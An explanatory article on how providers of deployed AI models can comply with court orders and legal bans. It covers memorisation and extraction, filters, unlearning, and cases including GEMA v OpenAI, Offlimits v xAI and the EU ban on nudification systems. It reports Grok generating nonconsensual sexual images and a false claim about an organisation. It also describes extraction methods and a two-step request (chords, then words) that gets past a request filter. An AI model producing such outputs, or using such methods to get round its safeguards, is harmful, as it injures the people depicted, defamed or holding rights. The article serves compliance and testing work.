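# Making deployed AI models comply with court orders and narrow legal bans

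## Where in a deployed AI system an order can be applied

Generative AI models produce text, images, video or sound on request. Some of this output is unlawful, such as the full lyrics of a song still in copyright or a sexual image of a real person who has not consented. Courts and regulators have started to respond with orders, which are binding instructions to the provider (the company that runs the model) to stop or prevent something. A banned output is any output that an order forbids the model to produce.

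An injunction is an order of this kind from a court. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) barred OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, from reproducing the lyrics of nine German songs, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Lawyers call the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), GEMA v OpenAI, after the music-rights society that sued. A court can also make an interim order, which applies while the case is undecided and is based on a quicker look at the evidence. A regulator, a public authority with powers set by statute, can issue an order without a lawsuit, though the provider can usually challenge it in court.

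A provider cannot obey such an order by deleting a file, because a model has no separate file for each song. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) explains that even the people who build models typically don't know where in them a given piece of information sits. The provider's other options depend on how a model produces an answer.

### How a model produces an answer

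A language model consists mostly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it responds. During training, software goes through a huge collection of documents and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The weights then stay the same unless someone trains the model further.

When a user sends a message, the model computes a score for every token that could come next, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. In Lemley and Cooper's example, a model given "The dog barked at the" may assign "cat" a higher probability than "chair" or "moon". A step called decoding then picks one token. The software adds it to the text, runs the longer text through the model, and repeats these steps until the answer is complete.

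Decoding usually involves chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give the standard formula for the probability of picking token $v$:

$$P(v) = \frac{e^{y(v)/T}}{\sum_{u} e^{y(u)/T}}$$

Here $y(v)$ is the model's score for token $v$, $T$ is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that at $T = 1$ one token has probability 0.9 and the only alternative has 0.1. The first token's probability rises to about 0.99 at $T = 0.5$ and falls to 0.75 at $T = 2$. In the limit as $T$ approaches zero, the system always picks the most likely token, which engineers call greedy decoding. Many systems also discard all but the $k$ most likely tokens before drawing one at random.

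GEMA and OpenAI disagreed about this randomness. GEMA argued that a trained model always yields the same probabilities for the same input, and that OpenAI had added the randomness by choice and could switch it off. OpenAI denied that its technology had a separate decoding stage after the model, and said that always choosing the most likely token, known as greedy decoding, can make a model worse, for example by trapping it in repetition. The dispute has limited bearing on compliance with an order, because greedy decoding can reproduce a banned text just as well as random decoding can.

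### Why a banned output can appear once in many tries

A model has memorised a piece of its training data if its weights allow it to reproduce that piece, and extraction is getting the model to output it. Lemley and Cooper describe an extreme case from *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), a paper they both worked on. Given a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B generated a near-exact copy of the whole 304-page book, a 99.2% match. The researchers used beam search, a decoding method that keeps several candidate continuations at each step and involves no randomness, so the same prompt gave the same result every time. The same procedure did not work on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, although that book was also in the training data. So a model can't necessarily reproduce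 a work it was trained on.

Most compliance problems fall between these two cases. The chance that a model produces an exact passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each of 50 tokens has probability 0.99, the model produces the whole passage 61% of the time. At 0.9 per token, the chance is about 0.5%, and at 0.5 it is roughly one in a quadrillion. A long exact match is therefore hardly ever an accident, but a text that a model has memorised fairly well may still appear only occasionally.

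Hayes and colleagues found a good example in Pythia 12B, an openly available research model. They gave it 50 tokens from a training document and looked for the next 50. Greedy decoding got the first 36 right. At the 37th the correct token was only the second likeliest, so greedy decoding took another one and drifted away from the original. Random decoding reproduced the entire passage 16.2% of the time. If $p$ is the chance of a banned output in one try, the chance of at least one in $n$ independent tries is

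$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

which at 16.2% comes to 65% after six tries and 95% after seventeen. A single greedy test would have recorded no extraction at all.

An output that one user is unlikely to see can still occur many times across a large service. Suppose a question produces banned lyrics once in 10,000 answers. Someone who asks it 100 times has a 99% chance of never seeing the lyrics, but a service that answers it a million times will produce them about 100 times. Hayes and colleagues suggest that a provider could cap the number of queries, but a cap on each user would do little if a million users each asked once.

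### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for the lyrics of "Atemlos", one of the nine songs. GEMA's lawyers collected evidence with questions this plain ("Wie lautet der Text von ...").

Before the model processes a user's message, the provider's software puts the system prompt in front of it, a set of instructions included in every conversation. A provider under an order can add a line telling the model not to reproduce the nine lyrics. This change is easy to make and takes effect at once, but it depends on the model following the instruction, because the lyrics are still in the weights. *GUARD* (2025), a paper on making models behave as if they had forgotten something, uses this sort of instruction as a simple baseline.

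The provider can also check the user's question. A filter might search it for song titles or send it to a classifier, a second model that judges whether a request or an answer falls under the ban. If the check finds a problem, the system refuses the request without running the main model. But a question is weak evidence of what the answer will contain. GEMA's lawyers also tried asking for a song's guitar chords and then, if only chords came back, for the words. A filter looking for requests for lyrics would have let the first question through.

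The next point is the choice of each token, where the provider can rule out particular continuations because it runs the decoding software. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in language models, describes a method that compares short runs of output with a stored list of training text and generates new tokens until the match disappears, so the user gets an answer that departs from the original wording. Image generators often do not build a picture token by token and so lack this point, but the other points on this path have counterparts for images.

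The provider can also check the answer after the model generates it. A matching filter blocks output that overlaps with a stored list of banned texts. Where no exact list is possible, as with sexual images, a classifier can block the output instead. *GUARD* describes a version in which the software replaces an offending answer with a fixed "I'm not sure". Checking is harder when a chatbot displays its answer while generating it, as many do. Waiting for the full text delays every reply, but checking along the way may let the user see some banned text, such as a verse, before the filter acts.

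Changes to the weights happen before any request arrives. Refusal training further trains a model to decline certain requests. Unlearning changes the weights so that the model behaves as if it had not learned certain material, which researchers call the forget set. Retraining rebuilds the model from the start without that material. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning that shares its short title with the earlier one, also lists an in-between option, in which an add-on module alters the model's intermediate calculations while the original weights stay frozen.

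Ren and colleagues distinguish methods meant to remove knowledge from those meant to suppress it, and they count refusal training as suppression even though it changes the weights. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers use the word "unlearning" too loosely, likewise treats methods that leave the weights unchanged as external filters. The difference between removal and suppression matters legally in the Munich case because the injunction covers copies of the lyrics inside the model as well as in its answers.

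### Where the banned material comes from

Lyrics in a chatbot's answer can come from sources other than the model's weights. A chatbot with web search can copy them from a page it fetches. GEMA's lawyers ruled this out in their tests by switching off web search in the custom chatbots they set up. The user can also supply the lyrics by pasting in a garbled version and asking for a clean one. With images, the problem often comes entirely from what the user supplies. For example, someone can upload a photograph of a classmate and ask for a nude version, and the model can produce one without any training data about that person.

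Unlearning and retraining affect only what the model learned in training. *UnUnlearning* (2024) argues that a model can behave as if it had never lost the forgotten knowledge once someone reintroduces it in the user's message. The paper concludes that even perfect unlearning would also need a content filter. The table lists each point of intervention against each source of material.

| Where the provider acts | Memorised material | Material from a web search | Material from the user |
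|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | If the model follows it | If the model follows it | If the model follows it |
| Filter on the request | Only if the question gives the aim away | Only if the question gives the aim away | Yes, the material is in the request |
| Choice of each token (text only) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Filter on the answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unlearning or retraining | Partly | No | No |

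"Yes" in the table means only that the method can reach the material, since all these methods make mistakes. "Partly" appears because models generalise. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a provider that removes every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data and retrains, but could still have a model that draws something very like him from everything else it learned. This is much less of a concern for the exact words of a song than for a character or a kind of image.

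### Misses, over-blocking and collateral loss

A miss is a banned output that gets through. To measure misses, a tester writes a set of prompts that might produce banned material, runs each of them many times, and calculates the share of answers that contain it. The result depends heavily on the prompts, so a miss rate is hard to interpret without a description of them. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports how often at least one of ten answers contained 50 or more consecutive tokens of training text. The figure was 3.3–7.2% for generic prompts, 10.7–16.2% for more specific prompts, and 21.1–35.9% for prompts that quoted the start of a training document.

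The definition of a match also matters. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) notes that researchers commonly give a model 50 tokens of a text and require its next 50 to match the original exactly. ChatGPT's versions of the nine songs contained changes, and the Munich injunction covers partial and altered lyrics, so an exact-match test could pass answers that violate the order.

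Over-blocking, the opposite error, means refusing or removing output that the order allows. To measure it, the tester sends lawful requests that are close to the ban, such as requests for a summary of "Atemlos", the name of its lyricist, or the words of an unrelated poem with the same title, and counts how many the system refuses. Even a low over-blocking rate can produce many wrongful refusals, because lawful requests far outnumber banned ones. If 100 out of a million requests seek the banned lyrics, and a filter misses 5% of those and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest, it lets through five banned answers, blocks 95, and refuses about 1,000 lawful requests.

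Collateral loss is the wider term for any loss of lawful usefulness caused by complying, including over-blocking and weaker performance on other tasks. Ren and colleagues use "utility" to mean the model's ability to respond accurately to everything outside the forget set, which is what a provider hopes to keep. The usual check is to run the same tests of general ability before and after the change and compare the scores. With a filter outside the model, most of the loss will be over-blocking and delay, whereas a change to the weights can affect answers on subjects unrelated to the order.

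### Chatbots, programming interfaces and downloadable weights

How much of this a provider can do depends on how people access the model. A provider that runs its own chatbot controls every step from the system prompt to the final check.

Many businesses instead use a programming interface, or API, through which their own software sends requests to the provider's servers. The business writes its own instructions, and advanced users can set the temperature, as LG München I noted. The provider can still filter inputs and outputs, but its rules now have to take priority over the customer's. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, gives an example in which a developer tells the model that it is a library assistant and can output any book in full. When a user asks for the full text of a book, the correct response is to refuse and offer a summary. OpenAI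 has since replaced that version, as it announced in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

Some providers publish the weights for anyone to download. Whoever runs a downloaded copy chooses the decoding method and the system prompt, and can leave out every filter. The only safeguards that remain in the copy are changes the provider made to the weights before publication, and further training may undo them. If an order arrives after publication, the provider can release a cleaned version, but this does not change the copies people have already downloaded.

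## What courts and regulators have ordered so far

Most orders so far concern copyrighted songs, sexual images, or false statements about a person or organisation. Some forbid only certain outputs, while others forbid keeping a work in the weights or using it for training.

### Songs

The injunction in GEMA v OpenAI bars OpenAI from copying the nine lyrics, in whole or in part, inside its language models, as happened in GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It also bars OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics or making them publicly available in a chatbot's answers, including in altered form. If OpenAI violates the injunction, the court can impose a fine or, instead, up to six months' detention. OpenAI must also tell GEMA how often it used the lyrics in these ways and what it earned from doing so, and it owes damages that the parties have yet to calculate.

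LG München I based its ruling on the model on a broad definition of a copy. It held that a copy exists if a work is fixed in some physical form and people can perceive it with the help of a device. It compared the model to compressed audio and to a kind of JPEG file in which the information about a picture is scattered throughout. The court found it sufficient that simple questions made the model produce recognisable versions of the lyrics, so nobody had to show where in the weights a song is stored.

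OpenAI relied on an exception in German copyright law for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns. The court accepted that the exception covers copies made while assembling training data, which GEMA had not sued over. But it held that the exception does not cover memorised lyrics, because a copy in the weights serves no further analysis. The judges added that if current technology cannot prevent memorisation, the exception does not cover training on copyrighted works.

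According to the court, a copy exists even if retrieving it takes special knowledge, such as full access to the model's parameters. That difficulty might affect whether the work is publicly available, but not whether there is a copy. By that reasoning, a perfect filter on ChatGPT's answers would satisfy the ban on outputs, but OpenAI would still breach the ban on copies in the model unless it changed the model, replaced it or got a licence.

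The court refused OpenAI's request for six months to adapt. GEMA's lawyers had sent a warning letter in November 2024, a year before the judgment, and OpenAI had said that training a new model takes about six months. Withdrawing GPT-4 from ChatGPT in Germany in April 2025 did not help OpenAI, because under German law one infringement creates a presumption that the defendant will infringe again. The defendant can remove that presumption only by giving an unconditional promise to stop, with a penalty for breaking it, which OpenAI did not give.

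German law sometimes lets an infringer pay compensation instead of obeying an injunction, but only if the infringement was neither intentional nor negligent. The court found that OpenAI had known about memorisation since at least 2021, when Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published a study of it. OpenAI had confirmed to the researchers that passages they extracted from its GPT-2 model were in the training data, and an OpenAI employee co-wrote the study.

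The judgment is not final. The Bavarian court database lists an appeal at the Higher Regional Court of Munich, with no decision date. GEMA can enforce the injunction in the meantime if it deposits €200,000 for each of the two parts as security to protect OpenAI in case the appeal succeeds.

GEMA won a second case in July 2026, against Suno, a US company whose AI generates songs. The judgment, LG München I (2026), protects the music of "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Rasputin", "Big in Japan", "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool", and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". It forbids Suno to:

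- copy these works in the United States to train a music-generating model;
- store them in Germany in the parameters of such a model;
- communicate them to the public in Germany by offering such a model, or an app that uses it;
- reproduce or publish altered versions of them, as in the outputs GEMA submitted.

The ban on training goes further than anything in the OpenAI case. Suno had trained its model in the United States on millions of complete recordings, and had bypassed YouTube's download protection to obtain the songs. Because an injunction applies to future conduct, the training ban mainly restricts what Suno can use to train its next models. The ban on offering the model affects the existing product. On its wording, Suno could breach it by keeping the service open in Germany while the works remain in the weights, even if no user ever receives a recognisable copy.

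Suno said it had safeguards against infringing outputs. GEMA replied that the company had introduced them only after the lawsuit began, and that they did nothing about memorisation. The fines are the same as in the OpenAI case. GEMA can enforce each of the four prohibitions before the judgment becomes final by depositing €150,000.

A US case over song lyrics led to a much narrower result. Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In January 2025 the court approved an agreement in which Anthropic promised to keep its existing safeguards against reproducing lyrics in Claude's outputs and to apply them to new models. If the publishers find that the safeguards are failing, they can complain to Anthropic, which must investigate and reply, and the court can settle any remaining dispute. The agreement does not require Anthropic to remove anything from the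 model's weights. In March 2025 the court refused the publishers' request for an order against training on their lyrics.

### Sexual images

In late December 2025 Elon Musk announced that users of the social network X could use Grok, his company xAI's chatbot, to edit pictures posted there. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the following 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X and xAI added restrictions during January.

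California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter that month, demanding that it stop the creation and distribution of such images. The letter has less force than a court order, because the attorney general would have to sue to obtain a penalty, but xAI will find it harder to plead ignorance after receiving it.

The Dutch non-profit Offlimits, which combats online sexual abuse, took xAI and two X companies to court. In March 2026 the Amsterdam District Court (2026) issued an interim order with two main bans on xAI. The first covers sexual imagery made with functions that leave people living in the Netherlands "partially or wholly undressed" without their express consent. The second covers producing, distributing, offering, displaying or possessing in the Netherlands anything that counts as child pornography under Dutch law. The X companies may not offer Grok on X while it breaks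 these bans, although only the first ban applies to the US company, X Corp.

The two bans have different legal grounds. An image of a real person is personal data, so digitally undressing that person without consent breaches the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. But a child in a generated image may not exist, so there may be no personal data to protect. For such images, the judge relied on the general Dutch law of wrongful acts and found that making them easier to produce falls below the standard of conduct society expects.

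The companies said they shared Offlimits' aims and had already taken effective measures. Their lawyers had written on 6 March that they "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok could still make such images of real people. On 9 March, Offlimits used Grok to produce a sexualised video from a photograph of a real man, and Grok never checked whether he had consented. The judge also noted that the companies had argued in the same proceedings that nobody can guarantee complete compliance. Offlimits did not have to prove how often the safeguards failed. It had raised reasonable doubt about whether they worked, and the companies had not shown that they did.

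Each of the three companies must pay Offlimits €100,000 for every day, or part of a day, that it fails to comply, up to €10 million. They must also confirm in writing that they have complied and explain how. The order took effect immediately.

Minnesota instead passed a general law, which took effect on 1 August 2026. According to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), the law forbids website operators, software developers and others to let users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not visible in the original photo. TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) put the possible fine at $500,000 per violation.

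xAI asked a federal court to suspend the law and lost at first. The judge found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. But an appeals court blocked the law in early October.

### The EU ban on nudification systems

On 2 December 2026 the European Union banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, as well as systems that produce child sexual abuse material. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds both to the list of prohibited practices in the EU's AI Act. The ban applies to every provider on the EU market without anyone having to sue first.

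For adults, the rule covers systems that create or alter "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person "engaged in sexually explicit activities". Unless the person has given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" to the making of that material, a provider may not put the system on the market or into service in either of two cases.

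The simpler case is an app whose intended purpose is to make this material. The other case matters for general image generators such as Grok, and it has several conditions, all of which must be met:

- The system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user features make the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
- Getting that result does not require "significant technical modification".
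- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" to "reliably prevent" the material, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and to "correct observed or reported misuse".

A provider therefore breaks the rule only if the prohibited result is reproducible and the provider's safeguards are inadequate, so one prohibited image is not enough to show a violation. Under a recital, part of the explanatory introduction that helps courts interpret the law, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. "Sufficiently reduce" seems to allow some misses, but the regulation gives no acceptable rate.

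The same recital lists measures a provider might use, including cleaning the training data, refusal training, filters, classifiers, limits on use, detection of abuse, and a procedure for reporting and removing material. It doesn't require all of them, and what is reasonable depends on the system and on how the provider releases it, for example as open-source software. Providers may keep developing the technical ability to make such images, since the ban applies only when they market the system or put it into service. An app meant for making intimate images with consent needs a reliable way to collect and show that consent.

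The EU ban prohibits fewer kinds of images than the Amsterdam order. It excludes realistic pictures of partly undressed people if they show neither intimate parts nor sexually explicit activity. If someone used Grok to put a clothed colleague in a bikini, the EU ban would normally not cover the picture, but the Amsterdam order might if the court regarded it as sexual imagery of a partly undressed person. The EU ban also excludes cartoonish bodies and edits that only brighten an existing intimate picture or change its background. An edit that exposes more of the body is prohibited even if the original was already intimate.

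Penalties can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. The 7% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. On the ban's first day, the European Commission also used the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms, to send questions to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about how nudification apps reach people through their services.

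Parliament and the member states added the ban late. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not contain it, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The Council, which represents the member states, included a version in its negotiating position of March 2026, after the Grok images had appeared, and the European Parliament proposed its own at the same time. The digital rights network EDRi was unenthusiastic, and its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) describes the new prohibitions as "purported to address real harms".

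### False statements

Orders about false statements are harder to turn into a technical rule, because a model can express the same claim in many ways. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim injunction against xAI after Grok's account on X falsely stated that Campact, a German campaign organisation, was funded with taxpayers' money. The court treated the model's statement as xAI's own. German law caps the fine at €250,000 per breach, as in the GEMA cases.

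In a related claim against OpenAI, GEMA sought to stop ChatGPT from naming the nine songs' lyricists as the authors of its garbled versions. LG München I rejected this claim, partly because ChatGPT had attributed two of the texts to the bands that perform the songs rather than the lyricists.

For the other songs, the court held that the right GEMA relied on protects people against being named as the author of someone else's work, but ChatGPT's versions were still reworkings of the lyricists' own songs. Being credited with them affected the lyricists only in their professional lives, where the law gives weaker protection, and did not expose them to anything as serious as stigma or social exclusion. The court also saw no need for a separate order against the attribution, because it had already forbidden OpenAI to produce the altered lyrics.

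The Hamburg and Munich decisions are compatible because they concerned different complaints. Campact objected to a false claim about its own finances, while the lyricists objected to ChatGPT's altered versions of songs they had written. A provider therefore can't assume that every factual error about a person will lead to an injunction.

### Whether the user or the provider is responsible

AI companies often argue that the user is responsible for an output because nothing appears until someone asks for it. OpenAI made this argument before LG München I, comparing its models to recording equipment that customers use to make private copies. The court rejected the comparison because users had only asked simple questions, while OpenAI had chosen the training data, designed the models' architecture and trained them, which put the lyrics in the weights.

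This conclusion also meant that OpenAI could not rely on Germany's private copying exception, which covers only natural persons copying for non-commercial purposes. The exception might have applied if the court had regarded the user as making the copy, rather than OpenAI, which is a company.

The court left open one exception, in which responsibility might pass to a user who deliberately provokes an output. It did not have to decide what counts as provocation, because GEMA's questions contained none of the lyrics. The case would be harder if a user pasted in half a song and asked for the rest, or spent an hour trying to get round a filter.

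The Suno case came closer to that line. GEMA's staff and lawyers obtained the songs by entering the complete original lyrics, the title and a musical style. GEMA argued that this was not provocation, because lyrics determine little about a melody beyond which syllables are stressed and many Suno users enter existing lyrics. LG München I still banned the outputs. A detailed prompt therefore doesn't always shift responsibility to the user, at least where the model supplies the protected part, in this case the music.

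xAI and the X companies argued before the Amsterdam District Court that users make the images and merely use Grok as a tool. The court found that it did not need to decide who was liable. It reasoned that xAI controls what Grok can do and so was the right party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not it shared legal responsibility for them with users. This basis for an order is less demanding than the one in Munich. It also suits image editing, where the user often supplies the photograph.

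The EU ban applies differently to providers and deployers. A provider breaks it by marketing a system that is meant for prohibited images or has inadequate safeguards. A deployer, the AI Act's term for someone who uses a system under their own authority, breaks it only by using the system in order to make such material, so accidental output doesn't count. The ban still covers a deployer who deliberately gets around good safeguards, and the provider may then have to correct the weakness.

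The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities, and the new regulation did not change that definition. A teenager who makes a nude picture of a classmate at home would therefore probably fall outside the ban, although other laws may well apply. Stanciuc reports that the ban covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose, which is too broad.

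xAI has meanwhile tried to hold a user responsible in court. In July 2026 it sued a man in South Carolina for allegedly using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material, the first case of its kind, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. Later that month Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, reported on a claim in the opposite direction. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, asked the High Court in London to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok after it had produced sexualised images of her.

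These positions are compatible, because a court can penalise the user for making an image and still order the provider to stop its system from making more. But if courts held only users responsible, victims would have to pursue users one at a time, and the system would stay as it was.

### Reasons for refusing an order

The court in Concord v Anthropic refused the order on training mainly because the publishers had not shown irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later payment could not compensate. US courts usually require this before they grant an injunction while a case is still running. German courts do not require it for a final injunction in a copyright case, which helps explain why GEMA obtained more than the publishers. The Munich judgments also came after a full hearing, while the publishers were asking for an early order when US courts had not yet settled whether training on copyrighted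 works is fair use.

The judge also found the publishers' request poorly defined. It extended beyond the songs named in the lawsuit to a large and changing catalogue, so Anthropic could not easily have known what to exclude. This objection is strong for training, where a company needs to identify the material before it starts, but weak against an order such as the one in GEMA v OpenAI, which had the nine texts attached.

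In Munich, OpenAI mainly objected that an injunction would do disproportionate damage. It cited the value of its technology for education, science and the economy, and so for people outside the dispute. LG München I gave these interests only indirect weight. It reasoned that other companies offer similar models and that OpenAI could avoid the injunction by taking out a licence.

The answer about licences works for songs, whose owners may be willing to sell permission, but it is less convincing as a reply to the concern about users. If removing nine songs made OpenAI's model worse at other tasks, people who had never asked for lyrics would get worse results. How much worse would depend on the removal method. The court did not need to measure this effect because OpenAI had not shown that it would suffer any special hardship.

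In Amsterdam the companies said that an order was unnecessary because they had already solved the problem. The judge replied that in that case they would never have to pay a penalty. This is a fair answer to a company that says the banned output is impossible, but less fair to one that has made it very rare, because a daily penalty for non-compliance could apply on any day the output appears even once.

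The table shows which parts of an AI system each order or law covers and, where known, its status in early December 2026.

| Order or law | Content | Outputs | Weights | Training | Penalty | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMA v OpenAI, November 2025 | Nine song lyrics | Yes | Yes | No | Up to €250,000 per breach | Appeal listed; enforceable if GEMA deposits security |
| GEMA v Suno, July 2026 | Five musical works and one chorus | Yes | Yes | Yes | Up to €250,000 per breach | Enforceable if GEMA deposits security |
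| Concord v Anthropic, January 2025 | Song lyrics | Yes, through existing safeguards | No | No; refused in March 2025 | None fixed in advance | Agreement approved by the court |
| Offlimits v X.AI, March 2026 | Sexual images of people without consent; child sexual abuse material | Yes | No | No | €100,000 a day, up to €10 million per company | Interim order, enforceable immediately |
| California's letter to xAI, January 2026 | Sexual images of people without consent; child sexual abuse material | Yes | No | No | Only through a lawsuit | Demand, not a court order |
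| Minnesota's statute, August 2026 | Intimate images of identifiable people | Yes | No | No | $500,000 per violation | Blocked on appeal in October 2026 |
| EU ban, December 2026 | Intimate images of people without consent; child sexual abuse material | Yes, through a duty to have safeguards | No | No | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover | In force |
| Campact v xAI, September 2025 | False claim about an organisation's funding | Yes | No | No | Up to €250,000 per breach | Issued as an interim injunction |

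## What an order forbids and what counts as a breach

The Munich ban on outputs is one long sentence with two annexes, one containing the nine lyrics and the other screenshots of ChatGPT's answers. It leaves open details such as whether two lines are too many and whether a translation counts. An engineer needs these details to obey the ban, and a tester needs them to decide which answers are breaches. Guidance comes partly from the rules on how courts word and interpret orders, and partly from what a court requires before it imposes a penalty.

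### How specific an order has to be

In the United States, Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires an injunction to state its terms specifically and describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail. A judge can't meet this requirement by referring to the complaint or another document. The rule protects people who could face penalties for disobeying. An order telling a provider to "stop infringing the publishers' copyrights" would normally fail because it would only repeat what the law already requires.

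German courts also insist on clear wording. LG München I explained that otherwise the court that later enforces the order would have to decide what the order prohibits. But the judges accepted "partly" and "adaptations", although both words need interpretation. GEMA had tied them to the screenshots, and the court thought OpenAI could use these examples to work out whether a new output fell under the ban. Listing every possible excerpt and alteration would have been unmanageable, and filing a new lawsuit over each one would have been wasteful.

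A US judge would probably have had to word this order differently. Some US courts accept a document attached to the injunction, so the annex of lyrics might be acceptable, but the word "partly" with no minimum length would invite a challenge. The German approach has one advantage for engineers, who can use the screenshots as test cases, but they have only one conversation for each song and no examples of permitted answers.

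### Variations the order does not list

Under German law, an injunction also covers acts that differ from the proven infringement in detail but share its characteristic features. Lawyers call this the core doctrine (*Kerntheorie*). Without it, a provider could change one word of a lyric and argue that the result was something new.

For lyrics, the test is whether the original's creative elements are still recognisable, even if the overall impression is different. ChatGPT answered one question with the correct chorus of "36 Grad" and a second with an invented verse. OpenAI wanted the court to judge each answer separately, but LG München I treated the conversation as one output and found the chorus still recognisable despite the invented verse.

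The doctrine doesn't extend to other works. In 2014 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, refused to allow fines under an injunction about particular photographs when the defendant had used different ones, even though the infringement was otherwise the same kind. By that reasoning, the Munich order doesn't cover a tenth song, even one by the same songwriter.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar question in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland* (2019), after a Facebook user called the Austrian politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek a "corrupt oaf" and a "lousy traitor". The court held that a national judge may order Facebook to remove identical posts, whoever published them, and also equivalent ones. A post is equivalent if its message is essentially unchanged and it contains details specified in the order, such as the person's name. Any differences must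 also be small enough that Facebook can rely on automated tools instead of assessing the content itself.

That ruling interprets a law that protects hosts, companies that store content for their users, from a general duty to monitor that content. OpenAI would struggle to claim the same protection, because LG München I held that the company is responsible for what its models contain and so is not comparable to a hosting platform. The ruling is still useful for drafting orders, since it distinguishes what software can recognise from what requires judgement. For example, an order could require xAI to block statements that combine Campact's name with a claim of taxpayer funding, but a simple filter for those two elements would also block the true sentence "Campact is not funded by taxpayers".

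### Whether a ban on GPT-4 covers GPT-5

OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, three months before the Munich judgment, but the case concerned only GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The ban on copies in the model prohibits reproducing the lyrics "in language models", followed by the words "as happened in models 4 and 4o". Those words link the ban to the infringement GEMA proved, without expressly limiting it to those two models.

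Under the core doctrine, the ban would very probably cover a later model that had memorised the same lyrics, because the infringement lies in the memorisation. GEMA would still have to prove that memorisation. It could ask the same plain questions again, but if a filter now blocks the lyrics, the answers no longer show whether the weights contain them.

The ban on outputs is easier to apply to new models. It covers the answers of a "generative language assistant (chatbot)" and names no model, so OpenAI can't escape it by replacing the model behind ChatGPT.

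In the United States the result would depend more on the wording. The agreement between Anthropic and the music publishers avoids the problem by expressly covering new models. An order can also define the forbidden systems by their origin, as a California court did in *Capconvert v Brown*, a trade-secret case described in Faegre Drinker's *Defendants' AI Agent's Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026). The court's temporary restraining order, a short-term emergency injunction, covered any bots or AI agents "developed, trained, or prompted" using the claimant's information. Such wording could cover a new model trained on the outputs of an old one, which a list of version numbers would not.

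### The letter and the spirit of an injunction

A court can hold a US company in civil contempt for disobeying an injunction, and can then impose penalties to make it comply or to compensate the other side. The Supreme Court is now considering whether civil contempt requires a breach of the injunction's actual words.

In 2021, Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, won an injunction that barred Apple from prohibiting app developers from including buttons or links to payment systems other than Apple's. Apple then allowed the links but charged a commission, usually 27%, on purchases made through them. A district court held Apple in contempt, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed in December 2025. According to Apple's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), the appeals court recognised that the injunction's text "does not address commissions at all"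 but held that a company can be in contempt for violating an injunction's "spirit".

In June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear Apple's appeal. The question in *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026) is whether conduct that an injunction does not mention breaches it by violating its spirit, or whether the order must "clearly and unambiguously" prohibit that conduct. The Court has scheduled argument for 11 January 2027 (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026).

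Apple says other appeals courts look only within the "four corners" of the order, and that basic fairness requires explicit notice of what is illegal. Epic denies that the courts disagree, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Supreme Court Will Consider Challenge to Contempt Order*. Law360's *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'* reports that Epic's other main argument is that Apple deliberately tried to evade the injunction and that Apple's proposed standard would lead to "a never-ending game of whack-a-mole".

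Each side has some official support. The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government, backed neither company but rejected "spirit" as the standard, according to AppleInsider's *Amicus briefs show strong support of Apple's arguments* (2026). Levytam's *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal* (2026) reports that thirty-two states and the District of Columbia support Epic.

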